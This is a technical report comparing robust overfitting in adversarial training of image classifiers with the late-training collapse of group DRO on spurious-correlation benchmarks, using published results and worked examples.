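# Robust overfitting in adversarial training and the collapse of group-robust training: how far the parallel holds

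## Two ways of training for the worst case

A neural network classifier maps an input, such as a photograph, to a label, such as "waterbird". Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. The standard method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), lowers the average loss over the training examples. A network that does well on average can still fail badly in particular cases. A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can change the network's answer, and a network with high average accuracy can be wrong more often than right on some rare kind of example.

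Adversarial training addresses the first of these failures, and group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) addresses the second. Both minimize a worst-case loss instead of the average loss, and both can lose much of their benefit on new data when training runs long. Whether the same mechanism is responsible in both cases depends partly on exactly what each method minimizes.

### Adversarial training

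Write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th training input and its label, and $\ell$ for the loss. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, give the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

For each example, the inner maximization finds the perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ that raises the loss the most. The outer minimization finds the weights that minimize the loss under those perturbations. A common setting on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, measures the size of $\delta$ by the largest change to any colour value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). It sets $\epsilon = 8/255$, so no colour value can change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

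Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical for large networks, so practitioners approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss. It starts from a random perturbation and repeats the step

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta^{(t)}), y)\big).$$

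The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives, for each colour value in the image, the direction of change that raises the loss. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. Clipping is the projection step, which pulls back any value that has left the allowed range. Rice and colleagues' standard attack on CIFAR-10 takes ten steps with $\alpha = 2/255$. A colour value whose perturbation starts at +3 (in units of 1/255), and whose gradient stays positive, moves to 5, 7 and then 9, which clipping returns to 8. After the attack, training updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images, then starts a new attack on the next batch.

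PGD returns an allowed perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. The loss it finds is therefore a lower bound on the true inner maximum, and accuracy under PGD can overstate a network's robustness but never understate it. PGD training is also slow, taking an order of magnitude more computation than ordinary training according to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026). *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares alternatives that need less computation, still describes PGD training as the de facto standard.

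### Group DRO

The running example for groups is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine whether a bird is a waterbird. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A network that relied on the background alone would classify about 95% of the training set correctly but get all 56 of those images wrong.

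Sagawa and colleagues divided two existing datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI, in the same way. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and MultiNLI contains sentence pairs for which the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
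| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word in the second sentence | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) |

Group DRO needs to know the group of each training example, though not of test examples. With $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$, its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

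The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the examples in ERM's average loss, but whenever their average loss is the highest of the four groups, the group DRO objective equals that loss.

In rough outline, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it, the algorithm computes every group's loss, trains on the worst group, and repeats. The actual procedure is gentler. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one and, typically, equal at the start. At each step it draws a group uniformly at random, draws an example from that group, and makes three updates:

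$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q \ell), \qquad q \leftarrow q \Big/ \sum_{g'} q_{g'}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell.$$

The first update multiplies the sampled group's weight by the exponential of its loss times the step size $\eta_q$, the second rescales all the weights to sum to one, and the third takes a gradient step on the network, scaled by the group's weight. Suppose all four Waterbirds groups start at 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. That group's weight rises to 0.289 and the others fall to 0.237. The effect compounds over repeated draws. If the group's loss stayed at 2 while another group's stayed at 0.1, then after twenty draws from each, the first group would have about 45 times the weight of the second.

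An earlier version of group DRO picked the worst group at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. For convex losses, their smoother update is guaranteed to approach the optimum, with the distance shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) identifies the update of $q$ as Hedge, a standard rule in online learning for shifting weight among competing options. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so for networks the evidence for the algorithm is experimental. The algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

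### One formula, two sets of distributions

Both objectives are instances of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the worst expected loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions:

$$\min_\theta \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)].$$

In group DRO, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of the groups. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses. This average cannot exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when all the weight is on the worst group, so the supremum over mixtures is the worst group's loss.

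Adversarial training is harder to fit into the formula because it takes a separate maximum for each example, inside the sum. Staib and Jegelka showed how to do it in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017). Moving every input to its worst allowed position produces a new distribution. No point has moved further than $\epsilon$, so the new distribution lies within $\epsilon$ of the old one in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into another. The adversarial loss therefore cannot exceed the worst loss over all distributions within that distance. The two are equal for the version of the distance that limits the longest single move ($p = \infty$). Versions with finite $p$ limit a kind of average move instead. An adversary can then make smaller changes to images that are hard to disturb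 and larger changes to others, which makes it stronger than the one in adversarial training.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, express the same constraint as a cost function that is zero for moving an input by up to $\epsilon$ and infinite for moving it further or changing its label. The adversary therefore cannot change the class proportions. *Adversarial flows* (2024) also proves that adversarial training is equivalent to a DRO problem in which inputs can move but labels stay fixed.

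On Waterbirds, an adversary restricted to small perturbations could alter every photograph slightly, but waterbirds on land would remain 1.2% of the data. The group adversary cannot change the images, but it can make the population consist entirely of waterbirds on land, which also changes the class proportions. With four groups, it chooses only three free numbers, while a perturbation of a single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Comparing the four groups' average losses identifies the worst group on the training set, but finding the worst perturbation requires a search that may not find it.

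The two kinds of shift can also be combined. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) presents an algorithm that moves each training point to raise its loss, with a penalty on the distance moved, then updates the group weights from the resulting losses.

The common formula tells us little about late training. ERM fits it too, with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ that contains only the training distribution, so the formula cannot explain why adversarial training and group-robust training fail in a way that ERM does not. The choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ also matters once a network fits its data. Zero loss on the unaltered images minimizes the group objective, but a small perturbation of the same images may still produce a high loss.

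### The worst-case generalization gap

Let $\hat{R}(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on the training set and $R(\theta)$ the worst-case loss on the distribution that supplies the test data, for the same weights and the same kind of worst case. Sagawa and colleagues define the worst-group generalization gap as $R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta)$, and the definition carries over unchanged to perturbations. Calling the gap $\Delta(\theta)$ gives

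$$R(\theta) = \hat{R}(\theta) + \Delta(\theta),$$

or in words, test worst case = training worst case + gap.

The equation holds for any model and any cause of failure, because it defines the gap as the test loss minus the training term. It helps show whether a method has a poor worst case on test data because it never achieved a good one in training, or because a good one in training failed to carry over. But once the training term is close to zero, nearly all of the test loss is gap, whatever the cause. A network that fits the 56 waterbirds on land through incidental details of those pictures would show a large gap, and so would one that resists perturbations around its training images but not around new ones. Evidence for a shared mechanism therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as proofs that cover both settings or remedies that transfer from one to the other.

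With groups, the gap between the worst training loss and the worst test loss may not match any single group's gap, because the worst group can change between training and test. Suppose landbirds on water have a training loss of 0.3 and a test loss of 0.4, while waterbirds on land have 0.1 and 0.7. The worst training loss is 0.3 and the worst test loss is 0.7, so the gap is 0.4, although the two groups' own gaps are 0.1 and 0.6.

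Large gaps of this kind are a particular concern with overparameterized networks, which have enough weights to fit every training example. Fitting them all, with zero or near-zero training loss, is called interpolation. In ordinary training, interpolation usually does not harm average test accuracy, so long training is standard. Early stopping instead ends training, or selects a saved model, based on worst-case accuracy on held-out data. Weight averaging lets training continue but evaluates an average of the weights from many steps. A common form is the exponential moving average, $\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau \bar{w} + (1-\tau) w$, where $w$ is the current set of weights. With Pan's value of $\tau = 0.9995$, the latest 2,000 steps contribute about 63% of the average.

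### Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can fail through robust overfitting or catastrophic overfitting, but only robust overfitting belongs in the comparison with group DRO. In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy (accuracy under attack) drops in later training while the robust training loss keeps falling. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse that mostly affects training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack that researchers use because it takes less computation than PGD. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast training method of this kind, describes robustness to multi-step attacks dropping to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly.

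In a CIFAR-10 run that Pan tracked, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network still resisted the single-step FGSM attack used in training. Pan repeated the training with more frequent checkpoints and found that, during the collapse, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM attack no longer produced harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

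Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting, which shows up under a stronger attack on the training images, from robust overfitting, which appears only on held-out data, under the same attack used in training. They also produced robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training eventually collapsed with a step size of 10/255 but not with 7/255, where robust test accuracy still fell from a best of 46.3% to 40.2% at the end.

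In catastrophic overfitting, the training term of the gap equation is high, but the weak attack makes it look low. In robust overfitting, the training term does fall, as far as the attack can measure, but the gap grows by more than that term falls. Group DRO has no close counterpart to catastrophic overfitting, because its worst case on the training set is the maximum of a handful of group averages, which is hard to underestimate.

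## What the accuracy curves of the two methods show

Rice and colleagues tracked robust test accuracy over whole runs of adversarial training, so there is detailed evidence of what happens late in a run. The evidence for group DRO is mainly pairs of scores, one from a short run and one from a long run. Fuller curves exist for simpler methods that also give rare examples extra weight.

### Robust accuracy during adversarial training

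Rice and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, started at 0.1 and was divided by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Training ended at epoch 200. For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, they changed only the starting rate, to 0.01. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they continued training robust networks that other researchers had released.

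The table compares the robust test accuracy of the best checkpoint (the saved model that scored highest on this measure during the run) with the average over the last five epochs. The accuracies are 100 minus the published error rates. An $\ell_2$ bound limits the Euclidean length of a perturbation rather than its largest single change.

| Dataset | Norm | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Clean accuracy, best to final checkpoint (%) |
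|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 to 90.0 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$ | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 | 92.8 to 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 to 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 | 88.7 to 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 to 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 | 62.5 to 60.1 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 63.0 to 49.5 |
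| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 59.9 to 36.8 |

In the main CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked test images) peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. Accuracy on clean (unperturbed) test images rose slightly over the same period, so someone who monitored only clean accuracy would have had no reason to stop training.

ImageNet shows by far the largest falls, but they are harder to interpret. Clean accuracy also dropped in the ImageNet runs, by 13.5 and 23.1 points, and a network that gets worse on clean photographs will usually lose robust accuracy too. The scores were also noisy. The final $\ell_\infty$ figure of 14.5% has a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. The released $\ell_\infty$ network started at 33.6% robust accuracy and briefly improved to 37.3% before declining, and no record survives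 of how long it had been trained before release.

Robust accuracy also fell in runs that did not use standard PGD training, including the FGSM run that avoided catastrophic overfitting. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an explicit trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, it fell from 55.0% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10.

### The role of the learning rate

On the CIFAR datasets, robust test accuracy improves briefly after the first learning-rate drop and then declines for the rest of the run. To test whether the abrupt drop causes the decline, Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network. One lowered the rate linearly between epochs 100 and 150, and another lowered it by 0.01 every 50 epochs over a 500-epoch run. A third followed a cosine curve down to zero, and the fourth, a cyclic schedule, raised the rate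 to 0.2 before bringing it back to zero.

Robust overfitting occurred with all four schedules. The gentler schedules produced smoother curves, but each had a lower best accuracy than the abrupt one. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding a visible decline, with its best checkpoint near the end of training, but stretching it to 300 epochs lowered both the best and the final accuracy. Moving the abrupt learning-rate drop earlier, to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90, changed the best accuracy by less than one point, and accuracy still declined afterward.

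On SVHN the decline began before any learning-rate drop. In the $\ell_2$ run it started after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that the lower starting rate of 0.01 was already low enough for robust overfitting to set in. If so, robust overfitting depends on how long the network trains at a low rate, and the drop on CIFAR marks the start of that period.

Short runs fit this reading. FGSM training for 50 epochs with a cyclic schedule ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the 46.3% peak of the 200-epoch run, but the decline returned when training lasted longer. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES for 100 epochs also showed no decline. These runs end before robust accuracy starts to fall, so a short schedule has the same effect as early stopping.

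### Whether the decline starts before interpolation

Interpolation is a stricter condition in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because the network must fit every training image under attack. If robust accuracy fell only after the network interpolated, the parallel with group DRO would look close, because Sagawa and colleagues associate group DRO's failure with training loss approaching zero.

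Robust test accuracy starts to fall while the network is still making errors on attacked training images. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, convolutional networks with extra channels in each layer, at a range of widths. At every width, the checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy had a higher robust training error than the final model, so the network went on to correct some of its training errors as its robustness on new images declined.

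Networks with a width factor below 5 (fewer than five times the channels of the basic design) provide stronger evidence. They did not interpolate the attacked training images even by the end of training, but their robust test accuracy still ended lower than at their best checkpoint. Robust overfitting therefore does not require robust interpolation, although closer fitting accompanies it. This does not rule out a role for the unperturbed training images, which a network can fit completely while still failing on attacked ones.

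### Group DRO at convergence

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, and the pretrained language model BERT on MultiNLI. The long runs used ordinary regularization settings and lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.

By the end, both methods had fitted even the worst group in the training set almost perfectly, with at least 99.0% accuracy in every case. Test accuracy looked quite different:

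| Dataset | ERM, average (%) | Group DRO, average (%) | ERM, worst group (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the similarity to the training objective. An ERM network that classifies nearly every training example correctly, with almost no loss, also has almost no loss on the worst training group. It is therefore close to optimal for the group DRO objective.

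They write that they found "no improvements on worst-group test accuracies" from group DRO in these runs. This holds for CelebA and, within sampling error, for MultiNLI, but their own results contradict it for Waterbirds, where group DRO finished 16.9 points ahead of ERM. Sampling error is unlikely to explain that gap, since they give binomial standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.9 points for similar Waterbirds models. The Waterbirds collapse was therefore partial, and the two methods had different test results despite near-perfect training accuracy.

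Group DRO's short runs, which lasted one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI, give an estimate of how far its worst-group accuracy fell in the long runs. The short runs reached 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. The long runs finished 9.1, 47.2 and 11.3 points lower, respectively.

ERM's worst-group accuracy often rose while group DRO's fell. It went from 6.7% after one epoch to 60.0% on Waterbirds, and from 25.0% to 41.1% on CelebA. Group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds therefore shrank from 79.3 points to 16.9, mostly because ERM improved. Group DRO's own decline accounted for about three quarters of the lost advantage on CelebA and all of it on MultiNLI. "Collapse" is a fair description of what happened to group DRO's own accuracy on CelebA, but it fits Waterbirds less well.

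Sagawa and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed in these runs on Waterbirds and CelebA, so worst-group collapse doesn't require a sudden drop in the rate, and neither does robust overfitting on SVHN. But the two endpoints don't show when the decline starts, or whether group DRO also begins to lose test accuracy before interpolation.

### Weighted and balanced training

Unlike group DRO, importance weighting fixes the group weights in advance, often in inverse proportion to group size. According to Sagawa and colleagues, *What is the effect of importance weighting in deep learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) showed that it has little effect on neural networks unless training also includes regularization. Importance weighting multiplies losses, as group DRO does, so it has little effect once those losses are near zero.

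LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, followed the process over training. They balanced classes instead of groups, for example giving blond and non-blond people in CelebA equal importance without regard to gender. This requires no group labels. They compared ordinary ERM with three ways of balancing:

- Upsampling draws examples from the smaller class more often, so each batch is balanced on average.
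- Upweighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the smaller class's loss by the ratio of the class sizes.
- Subsetting discards examples from the larger class, once and before training, until the classes are equal.

LaBonte and colleagues ran their tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments contains online comments labeled for toxicity, and its spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with three random seeds and no early stopping, and on CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

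With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on CelebA and CivilComments and ended no higher than it did without class balancing. It did not collapse on Waterbirds, even though the networks there reached a training loss of about $10^{-4}$, compared with about $10^{-3}$ on the other two datasets. A closer fit to the training data therefore does not, on its own, predict the datasets on which accuracy will collapse.

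Subsetting, by contrast, avoided the collapse on CelebA, where it raised the share of blond men by discarding only people who were not blond. On Waterbirds it was harmful from the start, because cutting the landbird class to less than a third of its size also cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

LaBonte and colleagues believe that upsampling and upweighting make the network overfit to the rarest group in the smaller class, whose few examples are either repeated constantly or given large weights. The collapse is not inevitable, though. They note that Idrissi and colleagues had earlier obtained good results from upsampling on the same datasets, after extensive tuning that required group labels.

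Class balancing does not minimize a worst-group loss, so these curves provide only limited evidence about group DRO. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, came closer to that setting by applying the same three techniques to groups. They used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, again with three seeds. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply on CelebA and CivilComments under both upsampling and upweighting. Under upweighting, it also collapsed on MultiNLI but declined only mildly on Waterbirds.

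Repetition alone does not easily explain the differences between datasets. With group-balanced upsampling, the chance of drawing a particular example is inversely proportional to the size of its group. Based on the group sizes that LaBonte and colleagues list, an image from the smallest group would appear about 62 times as often as one from the largest on Waterbirds, and about 52 times as often on CelebA. The ratio is only about 12 on CivilComments, yet accuracy collapses there and barely declines on Waterbirds. The better stability of subsetting within a dataset suggests that repeating or upweighting rare examples matters, but something else must determine how much damage this does from one dataset to another.

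On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues report a collapse only for upweighting, even though upsampling has the same expected loss. They attribute the collapse to excessive weight on noisy minority examples. Whatever the cause, the objective alone does not determine what happens late in training, and how the optimizer encounters the examples can also matter.

### How much of the benefit remains

Falls in percentage points are hard to compare across the two methods because ordinary training starts from such different levels. A measure of retained gain puts them on one scale:

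$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{A_{\text{final}} - B}{A_{\text{best}} - B}.$$

$A_{\text{best}}$ and $A_{\text{final}}$ are the robust method's best and final worst-case test accuracies, and $B$ is the worst-case accuracy of ordinary training at the end of its run. A value of 100% means the method kept its whole advantage over ordinary training, and 0% means it ended with the same worst-case accuracy. Neither Rice and colleagues nor Sagawa and colleagues uses this measure. The percentages below are calculated for this report from their published scores, taking group DRO's short-run score as its best.

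| Method and dataset | Ordinary training, $B$ (%) | Best (%) | Final (%) | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, SVHN ($\ell_\infty$) | 0 (assumed) | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0 (assumed) | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-100 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0 (assumed) | 28.1 | 21.4 | 76% |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet ($\ell_\infty$) | 0 (assumed) | 37.3 | 14.5 | 39% |
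| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 60.0 | 86.0 | 76.9 | 65% |
| Group DRO, MultiNLI | 65.7 | 77.7 | 66.4 | 6% |
| Group DRO, CelebA | 41.1 | 88.3 | 41.1 | 0% |

The zeros for adversarial training are an assumption, since Rice and colleagues' comparison did not include ordinary networks under attack. Some indirect support comes from Pan's collapsed FGSM network, which had 0.5% accuracy under PGD when it was in effect training on clean images. Using 0.5% for $B$ lowers the CIFAR-10 figure only from 86% to 85%. Any value above zero lowers retained gain, so the assumption can only make the adversarial figures too high. The ImageNet figure is more sensitive to $B$. If ordinary training had 5% robust accuracy there, the retained gain would be 29% instead of 39%.

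Adversarial training kept most of its benefit on the small-image datasets, while group DRO lost nearly all of its benefit on two of three datasets. But the ranges overlap, because adversarial training on ImageNet retained less of its gain than group DRO did on Waterbirds. The ImageNet figure is also very uncertain, since moving the final accuracy up or down by its standard deviation gives a retained gain from 15% to 63%.

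Sampling error matters on CelebA too. Its test set contains only 180 blond men according to LaBonte and colleagues, so a score of 41.1% on that group means 74 correct classifications. The exact tie between ERM and group DRO is partly luck. A difference of five points in either direction would not be unusual with samples of this size, and it would change retained gain by about 11 percentage points.

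The choice of baseline affects Waterbirds most. The formula compares both group DRO scores with fully trained ERM. If we instead compare the short group DRO run with the short ERM run, the original advantage on Waterbirds becomes 79.3 points, of which 21% remains. CelebA stays at 0% and MultiNLI at 6%.

The best scores are also not strictly comparable. Rice and colleagues chose their best checkpoints by test accuracy across whole runs, which can slightly inflate the scores. The short group DRO runs had a preset length and may have ended before their peak. Correcting for a missed peak would further lower group DRO's retained gain wherever it finished ahead of ERM.

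The most serious limitation of retained gain is that it depends on how badly ordinary training fails. Group DRO lost 11.3 points on MultiNLI, and adversarial training lost a similar 8.2 points on CIFAR-10. The first loss removed nearly all of the benefit and the second only a seventh of it, because ERM already reached 65.7% on the worst MultiNLI group but is assumed to have no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Retained gain measures how much of a method's advantage over ordinary training survives long training, but it does not separate the effect of the method from that of the dataset, the network or the length of training.

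### Larger networks

Larger networks do not make the failure worse in adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues raised the width factor of their CIFAR-10 network from 10 to 20, the best robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, so the fall during training narrowed from 8.2 points to 7.0. This is evidence against the idea that both failures come simply from having too much capacity to fit the training data, because larger networks should then make both worse.

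At the final checkpoint, robust accuracy first rose with width, then fell, then rose again beyond a width factor of about 5, which is a form of double descent. At every width, the final network was less robust than the best checkpoint. More width and more training both let a network fit its data more closely, but for the widest networks, extra width raised robust accuracy while training past the best checkpoint lowered it.

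Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the reverse for groups. They used a simpler method related to group DRO, a reweighted loss that gives each group equal total weight. On CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group but reached 74.4% worst-group test accuracy. Wider networks that fitted all the training data had worst-group test accuracy below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher.

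The Waterbirds experiment used a different kind of model, in which only a logistic regression was trained. Its inputs were $m$ features that a random matrix produced from the image features of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with $m = 90$, where the model was too small to fit the training set. Models large enough to fit it reached at most 57.6%. This supports a link between capacity and low worst-group accuracy, but it does not show what happens inside a deep network during long training.

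To find out when larger models hurt worst-group accuracy, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples. Each example had 100 noisy "core" features that depended on the label and 100 "spurious" features that depended on an attribute matching the label in 90% of cases. The noise had variance 100 in the core features and 1 in the spurious ones, so the spurious features gave a clearer signal. The best worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, came from a model too small to fit the training data, while the largest models levelled off at around 45%.

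They then changed the data. When the groups were equal in size, larger models had better worst-group accuracy than all of the smaller ones. Larger models also stopped doing worse when the spurious features were noisier than the core features or contained no information about the attribute. Size was harmful only when the majority was large enough and the spurious signal clear enough. Based on a linear analysis, they attribute this to a preference for solutions that memorize fewer examples.

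Later experiments with pretrained networks are more favourable to larger models. LaBonte and colleagues report that Pham and colleagues, in *The effect of model size on worst-group generalization* (2021), found that larger pretrained ResNet, VGG and BERT models did not harm worst-group accuracy. VGG is another family of convolutional image networks. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiments with class balancing, larger networks helped considerably more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy overall but did not change how it varied with model size.

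They also fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 image networks (a newer convolutional design) and BERT models, ranging from a few million to about a hundred million weights. With a suitable class-balancing method, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points among models that interpolated the training data and by up to 40 points among models that did not. Accuracy kept improving well past the interpolation point on Waterbirds and CelebA, but declined slightly past it on CivilComments. No BERT model interpolated MultiNLI.

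With unbalanced data or an unsuitable balancing method, larger models made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. This reduces the apparent conflict with the 2020 results, because Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues upweighted rare groups, one of the techniques that later collapsed on CelebA. Their simulation also predicts that larger models can help when the groups are balanced. Pretraining and network design differ between the studies as well, so the better results cannot be attributed to balancing alone. Still, larger networks can improve worst-case accuracy in both settings, and the harm observed in 2020 depends on the data and on how training weights it.

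## Proofs that long training returns the solution of ordinary training

Two theorems could explain why a worst-case method loses its advantage over ERM when training runs long. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that only reweight training examples, including group DRO, reach the ERM solution in linear models and very wide networks. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about adversarial training. After enough time, a very wide network reaches the solution that training without attacks would have produced.

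If both theorems described real networks, the two failures would share a mechanism. The theorem for groups describes real networks better, because the adversarial theorem depends on an attack that weakens as the network fits its data, and the attacks in real adversarial training don't weaken in this way.

### Why example weights do not change the endpoint

This section calls a network's weights "parameters" to distinguish them from the weights on training examples. A generalized reweighting method, as Zhai and colleagues define it, gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The weights sum to one and may change at every step. ERM keeps the weights equal, importance weighting fixes them in advance, and group DRO adjusts them according to the group losses.

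The argument is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x) = \langle \theta, x \rangle$, with the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(f(x) - y)^2$ and more parameters than training examples. Each step of size $\eta$ is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_i q_i^{(t)} \big(f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i.$$

Whatever weights the examples have, each gradient step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so the parameters can only reach points that differ from the start by such a sum. If the $n$ inputs are linearly independent, these points form an $n$-dimensional set. Fitting every label exactly imposes $n$ equations, and exactly one point in the set satisfies them. Any reweighting method that drives the training loss to zero must converge to that point, and so must ERM from the same start.

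In this example, two orthogonal training inputs of length one have labels −1 and +1. The parameters start at zero, the step size is 0.5, and the example weights $q_i$ are 0.9 and 0.1. Because the inputs are orthogonal, a step on one does not change the output for the other. Each step therefore multiplies an example's residual (the output minus the label) by $1 - 0.5\,q_i$, which is 0.55 for the first example and 0.95 for the second. With equal weights, as in ERM, both factors are 0.75. The last column of the table shows the output for a new input, $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$.

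| Example weights | Steps | First residual left | Second residual left | Output for new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 10 | 0.25% | 60% | −0.28 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 200 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | +0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 | 5.6% | 5.6% | +0.19 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 200 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | +0.20 |

After ten steps the weighted model has almost fitted the first example and has barely started on the second, so it assigns the new input to the negative class. At step 28 its output for that input changes sign. By step 200 the weighted and unweighted models are practically identical. Since the weights change the model during training but not the solution it finally reaches, they can help on new data only for a limited period of training.

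The argument requires the training loss to reach zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does when the step size is small enough and every example's weight converges to a positive constant. Without a condition of this kind, an example's weight could shrink so fast that the model never fits the example. If the second example's weight started at 0.5 and halved at every step, about 58% of its residual would remain however long training continued.

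Group DRO plausibly meets the condition under squared loss. If the losses shrink geometrically, their running total, which enters the exponential update of the group weights, stays finite, so each weight converges to a positive value. In a small test, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The group weights converged, and group DRO, importance weighting and ERM converged to the same parameters.

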